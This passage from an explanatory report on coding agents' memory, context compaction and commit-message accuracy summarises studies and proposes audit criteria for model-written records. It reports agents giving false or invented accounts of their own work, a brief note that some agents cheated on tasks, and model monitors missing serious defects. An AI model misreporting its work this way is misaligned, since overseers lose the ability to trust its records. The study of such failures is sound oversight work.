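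Anti-Persistence had an average success rate of 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for raw records alone, 49.0% for rules alone and 49.3% for both together. It had the best result in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type, in a comparison that also included four other agent designs. For Gemma, the Reflexion agent design did slightly better on household tasks (98.0% against 97.3%), and keeping both records and rules did better on science tasks (56.3% against 54.1%). Both differences are small enough to be chance. Even with the guidance it discards, Anti-Persistence needed about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with about 9.5 for raw records alone.

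Anti-Persistence also chooses what kind of guidance to write, so these averages don't isolate the benefit of discarding guidance. A narrower comparison isolates that benefit by using two versions that both wrote guidance for the task at hand, one of which discarded it while the other stored it for later.

| Model and tasks | Success when guidance was discarded | Success when guidance was kept |
|---|---|---|
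| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the guidance hurt in all four cases, though much less with the better-performing model. Guidance could do harm even when another model had checked it. When GPT-5.5 selected the best rules and Wang and colleagues added them permanently to Anti-Persistence, success on shopping tasks fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. But the same kind of filter raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% in a system that stored only rules.

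Good rules can still be valuable. In a small test on 30 tasks with simulated phone and computer apps, Qwen succeeded in 23% of attempts without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. An agent that always discards its guidance loses some of that benefit and has to relearn the same lessons. Discarding guidance also doesn't fully prevent the agent from repeating errors, because the raw records still contain the actions it took while following that guidance.

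### Following a planted error

Researchers can also plant a known error in an agent's memory and track it. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemDoctor*, using long conversations that included images. They changed a fact in a stored record to a plausible wrong value, let the memory system continue merging and updating its records, and then asked a question that depended on the fact. As a control, they repeated each run with the record's sentences reordered but no facts changed.

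Of 133 such distortions, 80% were still in memory at the end of the conversation. The system answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% in the control runs. In 97% of the wrong answers, it cited the distorted record as evidence, and a reader who checked the citation would find that the record supported the answer.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, deleting a fact caused fewer wrong answers than distorting it. With the fact deleted, 28% of answers were wrong, compared with 3% in the control runs. Distortions raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory contained the correct fact, but by only 10 points when another record or image did. When the system reviewed its own answers without being told whether they were right, it found no error in two-thirds of the failures caused by distortions.

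Rewriting sometimes removes errors. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in the third turn of constructed dialogues and followed it for twelve more turns, using two small models. The error gradually faded when the system rewrote a single memory after each turn, but it stayed when the system stored each turn as a separate entry. The study tracked only the planted error, so it doesn't show whether true details faded just as quickly.

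Some project records are revised and others are left unchanged. Agents may revise an instruction file many times, so an error in it may disappear. Git normally leaves old commit messages unchanged, so any agent that searches the history can still find a false one.

In the dialogues, errors disappeared from ordinary answers sooner than from memory. With Qwen2.5-7B and the rewritten memory, the planted error affected 58% of answers in the next turn and 4% after twelve turns. Direct questions about the fact could still bring out the error after it had stopped appearing in ordinary conversation. A period without visible mistakes is therefore poor evidence that a memory is free of errors.

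Xiao and colleagues also tried to reverse the error's effect. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, restoring only the conversation removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that correcting one record may not be enough. The error had also entered the conversation, where it could still influence the answers.

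Finding where an error began is difficult even with a complete log. For *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation of four memory systems as they answered questions about long dialogues. They traced 160 failures by hand to the earliest operation that caused each one. The best automatic method, which used GPT-5.4, identified the right operation in 46% of cases. The same model identified it in 19% when given the whole log at once. Git's history contains much less than these logs, because it doesn't show which earlier records an agent read before writing a new one.

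### Training on model-written records

Records can also influence later models through training. A model trained on public code may learn from millions of commit messages, and correcting one afterwards doesn't change what the model has learned.

Model-written commits are already useful as training data. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.3 million code changes that Claude Code, Codex or Cursor had helped to write in public GitHub projects. Models trained on it edited code better than models trained on older collections of human commits. Zi and colleagues point out that the agents' messages explain the purpose of a change in more detail, and that maintainers filter out poor changes. The filter is probably weaker for messages than for code, since most agent pull requests in the AIDev sample received no review.

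The result shows that the collection helps models edit code, but not that its messages are accurate or that models trained on them write accurate messages. This kind of training treats the commit message as an instruction and the diff as the correct response. A false message pairs an instruction with code that does something else, and an invented reason, like the one for deleting line breaks in poethepoet, becomes an example of a good explanation.

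Researchers have also shown that repeatedly training a model on its own output can degrade it. Rare kinds of content disappear first, according to Mohamed and colleagues' summary of this work. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models can avoid this degradation if synthetic data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. Public projects keep their human-written history and add new commits to it, so the earlier experiments don't settle what will happen with commit messages.

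False commit messages may make later models write more false ones, but this remains a conjecture. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same diffs, one with accurate messages and one with a known share of false ones. They would then need to check the messages each copy writes for new changes against the diffs and other evidence.

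## Summaries that replace an agent's working history

Agents also lose information during a single task. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens. A coding agent's working history contains the developer's requests, the agent's replies, and the files and test outputs it has read. When a long task fills the window, the program that runs the agent replaces the history with something shorter, usually a summary written by the model. This is called compaction.

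The summary is another model-written record, and the agent depends on it heavily. If the agent later writes a commit message explaining a change, it may know the reason only from the summary.

### How compaction works

Most coding agents follow roughly the same steps:

1. The program counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction near the limit, usually at 90–95% of the window according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
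2. It sends the history to a model, normally the one doing the work, with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
3. It starts a fresh context with the agent's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. The model no longer sees the old history, though the program often keeps a copy on disk.
4. The agent carries on. When the history grows too long again, the program summarises the old summary along with the newer work.

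Compaction varies between tools. Claude Code first tries simpler measures, such as shortening large tool outputs. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can warn the model to save important content to memory before compaction starts (UK AISI, *Compaction*).

The prompt that Salle and colleagues used with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, covers what the agent has done, what it is doing now, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also covers user requests and constraints that should persist, and important technical decisions with their reasons. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes the prompt for Pi, another open-source agent, which has headings for much the same content. Neither prompt has a separate item for options the agent rejected or for how sure it was of each statement.

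A program could avoid summarising summaries by summarising the full history each time, but this is slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes to write.

### Why no summary can keep every answer

The model writing the summary has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) describes how two different histories can then produce the same summary, so an agent that has only the summary can't tell which one happened. Suppose a history settles 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers but only half as many possible 19-bit summaries. Some histories must therefore share a summary, and for at least one of them the agent will get an answer wrong. If the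 model knew which question was coming, it could record the answer in one bit.

Tirmazi and colleagues make this precise with a standard problem from computer science. Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message. Bob then gets a question that Alice hasn't seen, and has to answer it from her message alone. Their theorem equates two quantities:

```
B(ε) = R(ε)

B(ε) = length in bits of the shortest summary that allows
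       an expected error of at most ε
R(ε) = length in bits of the shortest message from Alice that
       allows Bob an expected error of at most ε
```

The proof is short because the two problems are the same. Alice's way of writing a message is a way of writing a summary, and Bob's way of answering is how the agent uses it. Known results about Alice and Bob therefore apply to compaction.

The theorem covers one compaction, after which the agent answers from the summary alone. The question may come at random from a known distribution, or from an opponent who picks the hardest one without seeing the summary. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent who reads the summary first and asks about what is missing. It also gives only the minimum length a summary needs to hold the required information, and a real model may need a much longer one.

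A second summary written only from the first can't restore what the first one lost, so further compactions can only lose more. Tirmazi and colleagues do not determine how fast the errors grow. An agent can still recover a lost fact by opening a file, because the file is separate from the summaries.

In practice, a summary can be far worse than the best possible for its length. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. They stated in the prompt that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were under 2,000 characters and mostly described the kinds of address on the list. With these summaries, the model got 51% to 56% of the questions wrong, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it had the full list. By their formula, the best possible summary of the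 same length would still have led to wrong answers about a quarter of the time. The test is extreme, and a coding agent would normally keep such a list in a file and search it.

### Comparing methods of compaction

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding command-line programs without access to their source code. They compared ordinary self-summary with four alternatives:

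- clearing old tool outputs as well as summarising
- saving the full history to a file and giving its location in the summary
- removing older reasoning before summarising
- having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary

None of the four beat self-summary by more than the margin of error, and some did worse. On the research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 out of 1 when the program removed its reasoning, and fell by the same amount when Haiku wrote the summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss from either change. Salle and colleagues used only three papers and ran each task twice per setting, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

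The two models with million-token windows also had similar scores whether the program compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

Salle and colleagues think omissions from a summary do unusually little harm on these benchmarks. The goal never changes and the agent's progress is in its files, so the agent can look up most of what a summary leaves out.

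### Which instructions survive

An instruction given in conversation may not be in any file. Suppose the library's developer begins a session by telling the agent not to change the refund code. If the summary omits this instruction, the agent cannot learn it from the code.

The program-rebuilding tasks came with three such rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, yet the average number of rules missing from a summary rose from 0.92 for the first in a run to 1.93 for the tenth and 2.65 for the thirtieth. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

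Those differences probably explain part of the increase over time. When the program compacted at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and Opus about 5. The later averages therefore probably come mostly from the two GPT models, which dropped more rules from the start. The counts of dropped rules look sound, since a researcher who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with the model judge that made them. Where they disagreed, the judge had usually been too lenient.

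Dropping the rules didn't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of developers' logs. Of 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, 81% survived in the next summary. Losses depended on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
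|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

With a different judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. Neither figure measures how often agents later broke a missing instruction. An earlier test, *Lost in Compaction* by Wang and colleagues, found that far fewer instructions survived, about 17%, but it used mostly weaker models and simulated compaction by cutting histories off at 100,000 tokens.

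Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task. An agent can finish the payment fix without remembering that the refund code is off limits.

### What the files hold and what only the summary holds

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's progress a summary has to preserve. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and interrupted a successful attempt a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then summarised the history in a tenth of its length. The original agent continued from the summary and the saved files, and was allowed only as many actions as the successful attempt had taken after that point.

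On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it finished 68.5%. Compaction may not have caused all the failures, because even an agent with its full history might sometimes need a few more actions than the successful attempt took.

The web research and coding results moved in opposite directions. For coding, Chen and colleagues also ran tests without a summary, starting from either the saved files or the original ones.

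| Point of interruption | Research, with summary | Coding, with summary and saved files | Coding, saved files only | Coding, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

In web research, the agent's findings exist only in its history, so the later the interruption, the more the summary has to preserve. A coding agent saves much of its progress in files. When the interruption came late in a task, the saved files alone raised the coding agent's success rate from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added another 14 points. When it came early, the summary added nothing. But the coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, and few real agents would compact their history that soon.

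Chen and colleagues suggest that in coding the summary mainly has to preserve earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and unfinished steps. They didn't test these separately, but the files can't replace them. Suppose the library's agent first tried to fix the failed payments by sending each charge again, found that some members would pay twice, and undid the change. The files now look as if it had never tried. If the summary leaves out the attempt, the agent may repeat it, and it can't warn others against it in its commit message.

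The failed attempts were 18.2 percentage points more likely to include repeated work when the summary left out something important. Summaries could also present a tentative finding as fact. This error appeared in 56.7% of the failures where the agent stopped early or gave a wrong answer, and in 46.0% of those where it ran out of actions.

### When a summary changes what is settled

Woolford and Suzuki studied one decision that an agent lost in compaction. A user had asked why text copied from Pi's screen contained stray line breaks, and wanted an add-on to fix it. The agent, running on the small model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an add-on could intercept Pi's copy function and decided to build one. It recorded the decision only in its reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it replies. The first compaction happened before the agent had written any code for the add-on. Afterwards,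 the agent built a workaround and told the user that the original idea was impossible.

Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that compaction. They compared Pi's ordinary summary with two methods that shorten the history by fixed rules, without a model. These were pi-vcc, which the original session had used, and their own method, TC. TC keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word but removes tool outputs and reasoning. It also tells the agent what kinds of content are missing, that earlier statements are claims to check, and how to search the full history.

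| What the agent had after that moment | Runs that kept to the original plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| TC | 24 of 35 |
| TC without the guidance about missing content | 20 of 35 |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Pi's summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |

In 26 of the 35 summaries, the model stated flatly that an add-on couldn't do what the agent had just decided to do. Pi doesn't include the agent's reasoning in the summarizing model's input, so the model had to guess how the investigation had ended. Some agents adopted the resulting false claim about their own work. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a conclusion that came only from the summary.

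With Qwen, a negative summary didn't clearly make failure more likely, since several agents reread the code and changed their minds. The effect looks stronger with GPT-6.1 Terra. None of its 20 runs with Pi's summary kept to the plan, compared with 14 of 20 with TC, even without access to the reasoning.

Six of the 15 agents with the full history also wondered whether the plan would work or was acceptable, but each settled the doubt in the plan's favour. After compaction, an agent could easily arrive at the same doubt by reading the code, but it no longer had the argument that had resolved it. A useful summary would therefore record the objections the agent had considered and why it had dismissed them.

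This is a single case, and Woolford and Suzuki picked it because the agent had lost its way, so it can't show how often summaries reverse a decision. They were also testing their own tool.

### Telling the agent what is missing

With TC's guidance, 24 of 35 runs kept to the plan, compared with 20 of 35 without it. This difference could be chance (p = 0.18), and the experiment was large enough to detect only a big effect.

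The guidance did change what agents looked up. With it, 8 of their 37 searches of the old history were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without it, although agents could still search the same material. Six of the eight searches returned the original plan. Five of those agents adopted it at once and kept to it. The sixth had already settled on another approach before it searched.

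Claude Code gives similar guidance. After compaction, the agent receives a message that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation and may be out of date, along with the location of the full transcript. The same message includes an instruction to continue "as if the break never happened", which may discourage the agent from reading the transcript.

Access to the full history may not help much by itself, because an agent has little reason to search for a decision it doesn't know it made. When Salle and colleagues saved the history to a file and told the agent where to find it, scores on the research papers hardly changed for the two models with large context windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

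### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

An agent's behaviour after it starts working from a summary is poor evidence of whether the summary was good, because the agent will consistently follow a wrong plan if the summary contains one. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent continue with its full history while a second process writes the summary. In coding tasks, the agent completes an average of 3.7 steps in that time.

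A model judge then checks the summary against those steps to see whether it contains the facts the agent used and supports the same plan. If the judge rejects the summary, the system repairs the specific problem before the agent switches to it. In one example of a bad summary, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file unchanged. The agent followed an instruction in the summary to remove the function everywhere, which broke the code. With the full history, the agent would have moved on to testing, and a judge could have detected that difference.

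Chen, Pan and colleagues tested the system with two fairly small models. The system solved between 2.6 and 8.8 percentage points more coding tasks than ordinary compaction, for example 30.8% instead of 22.0%. In web research the gain was 1.3 to 4.6 points. Tasks also finished 11% to 40% sooner, because the agent no longer had to wait for each summary. The gain in accuracy came from checking the summaries. When they kept the parallel writing but accepted every summary, accuracy stayed close to ordinary compaction's.

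The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries in coding and 1.0% to 3.5% in research. But in some settings the program compacted at about a fifth or less of a task's usual length, so a single task could involve several summaries, any of which could be harmful. Much smaller models also worked as judges.

About 90% of the failures that Chen, Pan and colleagues traced to compaction were omissions, which are hard to find by reading the summary alone. The agent's next steps help reveal them by showing which facts it needs. In coding, 88% of the errors first became visible within three steps.

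The method can't easily protect information that the agent doesn't use until much later. If the next few steps don't involve refunds, the judge probably won't detect that the summary omitted the instruction to leave the refund code alone. For instructions like that, copying the user's messages into the new context word for word, as TC does, is safer.

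## Measuring whether a record can support accountability

A record supports accountability if someone who wasn't present can use it to establish what changed, who changed it, on what grounds, and with what checks. Most evaluations of commit messages have used an easier test: whether a message helps a colleague skim a change. The colleague has the diff open, knows the project and can ask the author about anything the message omits. An auditor three years later may have none of these advantages, and so may be unable to recover a missing detail.

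IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), from Ireland's audit regulator, requires financial auditors to document their work, evidence and main judgments so that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand them. The documentation must also record who did the work, who reviewed it and when. If auditors find information that conflicts with their conclusion, they must document how they dealt with it.

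Under the same standard, spoken explanations can clarify the documents but aren't adequate support on their own. This rule is useful for coding agents too. A developer can always ask a model why an old change was made, but without the original session, the model has to infer the reason from the diff and commit message that the auditor already has, so its answer adds no evidence.

Under the standard, auditors can leave out superseded drafts and needn't document every matter they considered. A short commit message can likewise be enough if the reader can find the rest of the evidence.

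### From failed evaluations to audit criteria

An audit should compare each claim with the evidence, since a high BLEU score shows only that a message resembles another text. Model judges are also much more accurate when they have the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that had the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.775, while judges without it reached at most 0.587. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound items that a judge passes and the share of faulty items that it catches, so guessing gives 0.5. In another of the paper's tests, judges with the source still had F1 scores of only 0.34 to 0.48, so having the evidence doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it well.

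A measure of faithfulness also has to count omissions. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. They suggest testing whether a scoring method can distinguish three reports about the same work: one that is overstated, one that is faithful, and one so cautious that it withholds real progress.

The reason a commit message gives for a change needs to be scored separately from its description of what changed. Zeng and colleagues tested a model judge that does this, and its scores had a rank correlation with developers' ratings of 0.65 for "what" and 0.78 for "why", compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for BLEU. But a judge that sees only the diff can't tell a true reason from a plausible guess, so an audit would first note whether the message gives a reason, then look elsewhere for evidence that supports it.

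*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) also distinguishes how much of the known rationale a stated rationale covers from how much it adds. It treats omissions as worse than additions. That ranking suits a reader who wants the full background, but in an audit an invented reason may do more harm than a missing one, because a gap at least prompts the auditor to ask about it.

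Some claims can't be confirmed or refuted. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes a checker that labels claims in a coding agent's reasoning as supported, refuted or unresolved, and must cite evidence for the first two labels. An audit also needs the "unresolved" label, because without it the auditor must either accept a claim that may be a guess or accuse the writer of an unproven error.

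"Cannot be verified" is also different from "unsupported". If the library's agent learned about the month-end delays in a conversation that nobody kept, an auditor can't tell whether the stated reason went beyond the evidence. A project with many unverifiable claims is keeping too little evidence, even if they are all true.

### A commit with five changes

Suppose an agent makes five substantive changes to the library's program in one commit, and the commit message makes four claims. The auditor lists the changes from the diff before reading the message, so that the message doesn't influence what the auditor counts as a change.

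| Change in the diff | Claim in the message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payment timeout rises from 5 to 30 seconds | "Raise payment timeout to 30 seconds" | Supported |
| The payment page shows a waiting notice | "Show a notice while a payment is pending" | Supported |
| The program logs failed payments | "Log failed payments" | Supported |
| The payment company's web address moves to a settings file | None | Omitted |
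| The check that only staff can cancel fines is gone | None | Omitted |
| None | "Payments no longer fail at the end of the month" | Unsupported, because nobody tested this |

Two percentages describe the result:

```
support  = supported claims / all claims
         = 3 / 4 = 75%

coverage = changes described by a supported claim / all substantive changes
         = 3 / 5 = 60%
```

Support is easy to inflate. If the agent deleted its last claim, support would rise to 100% while coverage stayed at 60%. If it split the first claim into three, one each for the old value, the new value and the file name, support would rise to 83%, but the reader would learn almost nothing more.

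Neither percentage reflects how serious the omissions are. Any member can now cancel their own fines, and a reader who relied on the message wouldn't know. The record fails the audit for that reason alone. If the message had included the missing staff check instead of the waiting notice, support and coverage would still be 75% and 60%, but the reader would have learned about the dangerous change.

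The auditor should therefore list each severe error alongside the percentages. Here the result would be 75% support, 60% coverage, no reason given for any change, and one severe omission, the removal of the staff check. An average over many records would almost hide that omission. If this commit were one of 1,000 and the other 999 messages covered every change, average coverage would be 99.96%.

Auditors also need to decide in advance which errors are severe. Their list might include unreported changes to access rights, payments or personal data, and false claims that tests passed. Two people should apply the list separately, as with any manual labelling.

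### Random samples and targeted checks

Few projects could afford to have people check every record, so auditors would usually read a random sample. If they check 100 records and find no serious error, the true rate may still be about 3%. When a share p of all records contains a serious error, a random sample of n records contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

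```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

n = 100:    p ≈ 3%
n = 3,000:  p ≈ 0.1%
```

In a project with 10,000 commits a year, a rate of 3% would mean 300 records with serious errors. The calculation also assumes the auditors recognise every serious error they see. If they notice only three in four, the limit rises to about 4%.

Random samples are especially weak when the danger lies in a few kinds of change. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 commits change who may do what in the program. A random sample of 100 commits would miss all 50 about 60% of the time. Checking those 50 directly would take half as much work and include every one.

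Financial auditors use both methods. In IAASA's examples, one auditor tests every 125th report in a shipping log, and another reviews all journal entries above a certain amount. Each records how they chose the items, so that others can see what the check covered.

For software, the counterpart of a large journal entry could be a commit that changes access rights, payments or logging. Auditors should find these commits from the diffs and the lists of changed files, because searching the messages for words like "access" would miss the commit in the example above. They should report these targeted checks separately, since the error rate among risky commits is a poor guide to the rate among all commits. A random sample is still worthwhile because it can reveal risks that nobody thought to check for.

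### A test of an automatic checker

A program that could check every record would remove the need for sampling. *HalluJudge* tested such a program at the software company Atlassian, on code review comments written by models. The results may not carry over to commit messages, which describe a change rather than point out problems in it.

The checker is a language model that reads a comment and the diff, then rates how far the comment departs from the diff on a scale of 0 to 4. A comment counts as a hallucination if it makes any claim the diff doesn't support. Researchers labelled 143 comments by hand and found 32 hallucinations (22%).

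They tried four prompts with two models. The best combination had Gemini 3 look for evidence for and against each comment before deciding. It reached an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for a plain prompt with the same model. The published average cost of $0.009 per assessment is for the plain prompt; the best one cost about $0.014. Even at the higher price, checking 10,000 texts would cost only about $140.

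The published scores don't establish how many of the 32 hallucinated comments the checker caught. The paper defines recall as the share it caught and reports 0.85, but no whole number of catches out of 32 gives that result. The scores are consistent with an average over hallucinated and sound comments, weighted by the number of each, so the more numerous sound comments count for more. By that calculation, a checker that labeled every comment sound would have an F1 of about 0.68, which makes the reported F1 less impressive than it looks.

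The reported 67% agreement with developers' preferences is weaker evidence still. It comes from 557 comments that developers had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in everyday use, 370 of them with a thumbs-up. Using the plain prompt, the checker judged 65% of the thumbs-up comments sound, and 69% of all the comments it judged sound had a thumbs-up. The 67% is the average of these two shares, and a checker that judged every comment sound would have scored 83%. The shares imply that the checker's verdict matched the developer's reaction in only about 57% of cases. Developers' reactions are also a poor test of accuracy, because developers may approve of a comment out of politeness or reject a true one as unhelpful.

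The method has two other gaps as an audit tool. It doesn't look for omissions, so it would pass the three true claims in the library's message without flagging the missing staff check. It also counts a claim as misaligned if nothing in the diff supports it, so it would reject a true reason that the developer gave in conversation. An auditor would mark that reason "cannot be verified". FaithDetector also reads the session log, but it too checks only the claims in a report and would miss what the report leaves out.

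When a model audits a record, the wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026), a model had to decide whether a code change made an earlier claim about the code false. Precision differed by 40 to 67 percentage points between two prompts that were identical except for the question. An audit that relies on a model should therefore publish its prompt and test that prompt on hand-checked records from the same project.

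A checker also needs somewhere to record what it finds. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge that monitored an agent handling customers' transactions. The judge detected serious defects in most rounds, but its form had no category for them, and it filed 113 of 114 under "brand voice". Its alerts covered fewer than a quarter of the systematic problems human reviewers found. An audit form with no category for severe omissions could fail in the same way.

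### When writer and checker make the same mistake

If a model writes a false message because it misread the code, a second model may misread the code in the same way and approve the message. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim:

```
J = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

J = share of false claims that both models accept
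p₁, p₂ = share of false claims that each model accepts
ρ = correlation between their errors
```

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% get past both, and the second model catches only half of the first's errors instead of 95%.

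Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models with downloadable weights judge fixed claims, then compared the models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims, and as many as 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false. Errors may be even more closely related when one model checks text that another has written.

Using models from different families helped little. With one method, which reads a model's internal activity instead of its answer, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a variant of the method, mixed pairs accepted a slightly higher share than same-family pairs. The gain is small because, by the formula, the same drop in correlation would lower shared errors only from 2.9% to 2.2% for the two models with rates of 10% and 5%.

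More capable models don't solve the problem by themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were also correlated between the two kinds of automatic judge, with the language models making nearly all of the decision models' confident errors.

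Adding more judges may therefore add little evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the example of eight out of ten judges preferring the same answer, three of them because they share a blind spot. The Atlassian researchers also averaged the verdicts from their four prompts. With Gemini 3, this gave an F1 score of 0.81, lower than the best prompt's 0.85.

One partial remedy is to ask the checker about both a claim and its opposite. If it accepts both "this commit raises the timeout" and "this commit lowers the timeout", it must be wrong at least once, and an auditor can see that without knowing which is true. With ordinary text answers, Gorbett and colleagues' version of this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. The test misses a model that consistently gets the direction wrong.

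Checking a record against a different kind of evidence, such as test results, is better than having another reader check it against the same diff. In the poethepoet case, a second model that read the code might well have accepted the false reason for the deletion, but the failing tests would still have contradicted it. Automatic checkers are still useful for choosing which records people should read first, but people also need to read a random sample of the records that passed to find out what the checkers miss.

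### Judging a message by whether it helps later work

Jiang and colleagues propose another way to evaluate commit messages, which is to test whether a message helps a later agent find the relevant change, preserve the behaviour that should stay, and avoid breaking anything else. This needs no reference message, and the project's own tests can do much of the scoring. It is also more demanding than asking for opinions, as Zhou and colleagues did when they had a model and human raters score messages for usefulness in maintenance. TraceMsg averaged 3.88 out of 5 from the model and 3.83 from the humans, but neither had to maintain anything using the messages.

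Jiang and colleagues haven't run such a test. In a follow-up to their repair experiment, they halved the number of commits in each history by merging neighbouring commits and joining their messages. Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. Merging also changed how much code each commit contained and how precisely the bisect result located the fault, so the drop can't be attributed to the messages.

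Even in a well-controlled test, a useful message could be false. Suppose the library's agent had written "Raise payment timeout to 30 seconds, as our new contract with the payment company requires", but no such contract existed. An agent investigating why the payment page hangs could search for "timeout", find the right line and fix it. The message would score well, but an auditor who asked why members have to wait half a minute would get a false answer.

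A usefulness test would also undervalue some true statements. An auditor may need the name of the person who approved a change to establish who was responsible. But that name rarely helps an agent fix a fault, so the test would give a message little or no credit for including it.

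## Keeping records tied to evidence and to an author

When an auditor finds a doubtful reason in an old commit message, the conversation that could confirm it is usually gone, and the author field may name someone who didn't write the message. Several designs try to prevent this by storing the evidence and recording who wrote the message when the change is made. Most are untested, or only their designers have tested them.

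### Structured commit messages

Stetsenko's proposal, called Lore, keeps everything in the commit message but divides it into labelled fields. It uses Git's trailers, which are lines at the end of a message that each hold a label and a value, so that programs can search them. In this format, the message for the library's timeout commit might be:

```
Stop payments failing when the payment company is slow

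Constraint: Payment company can take 20 seconds to answer at month end
Rejected: Send the charge again | members could pay twice
Confidence: medium
Directive: Do not set the timeout below 30 seconds
Tested: Full test suite
Not-tested: Slow answers from the real payment service
```

Three more fields record how much of the program the change could affect, how easily someone could undo it, and which other commits are related. Before editing a file, an agent would run a command that lists the decisions recorded in the file's history. The "Rejected" lines should stop it from repeating a failed approach, and the "Confidence" field preserves the doubt that later rewriting tends to remove.

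Stetsenko ran no experiment but proposes one in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one using Lore and the other using ordinary structured messages. With only one team using each format, a difference in skill could easily hide the format's effect or be mistaken for it.

The main objection to Lore is that an agent can put a false statement in a field as easily as in a sentence. A guess about month-end delays looks more authoritative when it is labelled "Constraint". A wrong "Directive" could be worse, since agents tend to obey written rules without checking them. Stetsenko considers the permanence of commit messages an advantage, but a false constraint would be just as permanent. He concedes that Lore "does not solve the trust problem" and claims only that it makes trust auditable.

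The best reply is that a program can check some fields, which is much harder with free prose:

| Field | What a program could check | What would remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Related | Whether the other commit exists | Whether it matters here |
| Tested | Whether the named tests ran and passed on this version | Whether they cover the change |
| Reversibility | Whether the tests pass after undoing the commit | Whether anyone could restore data changed in the meantime |
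| Rejected | Whether the session log shows the attempt | Whether the reason for giving it up was sound |
| Constraint | Whether a cited document exists | Whether the constraint is real |

Lore's fields would have to be stricter for this to work. Stetsenko's example lists "Single expired token refresh (unit)" under "Tested", which a program couldn't reliably match to a test run. The field would need the test's exact name and the location of its stored output.

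### Answers rebuilt from commits and sessions

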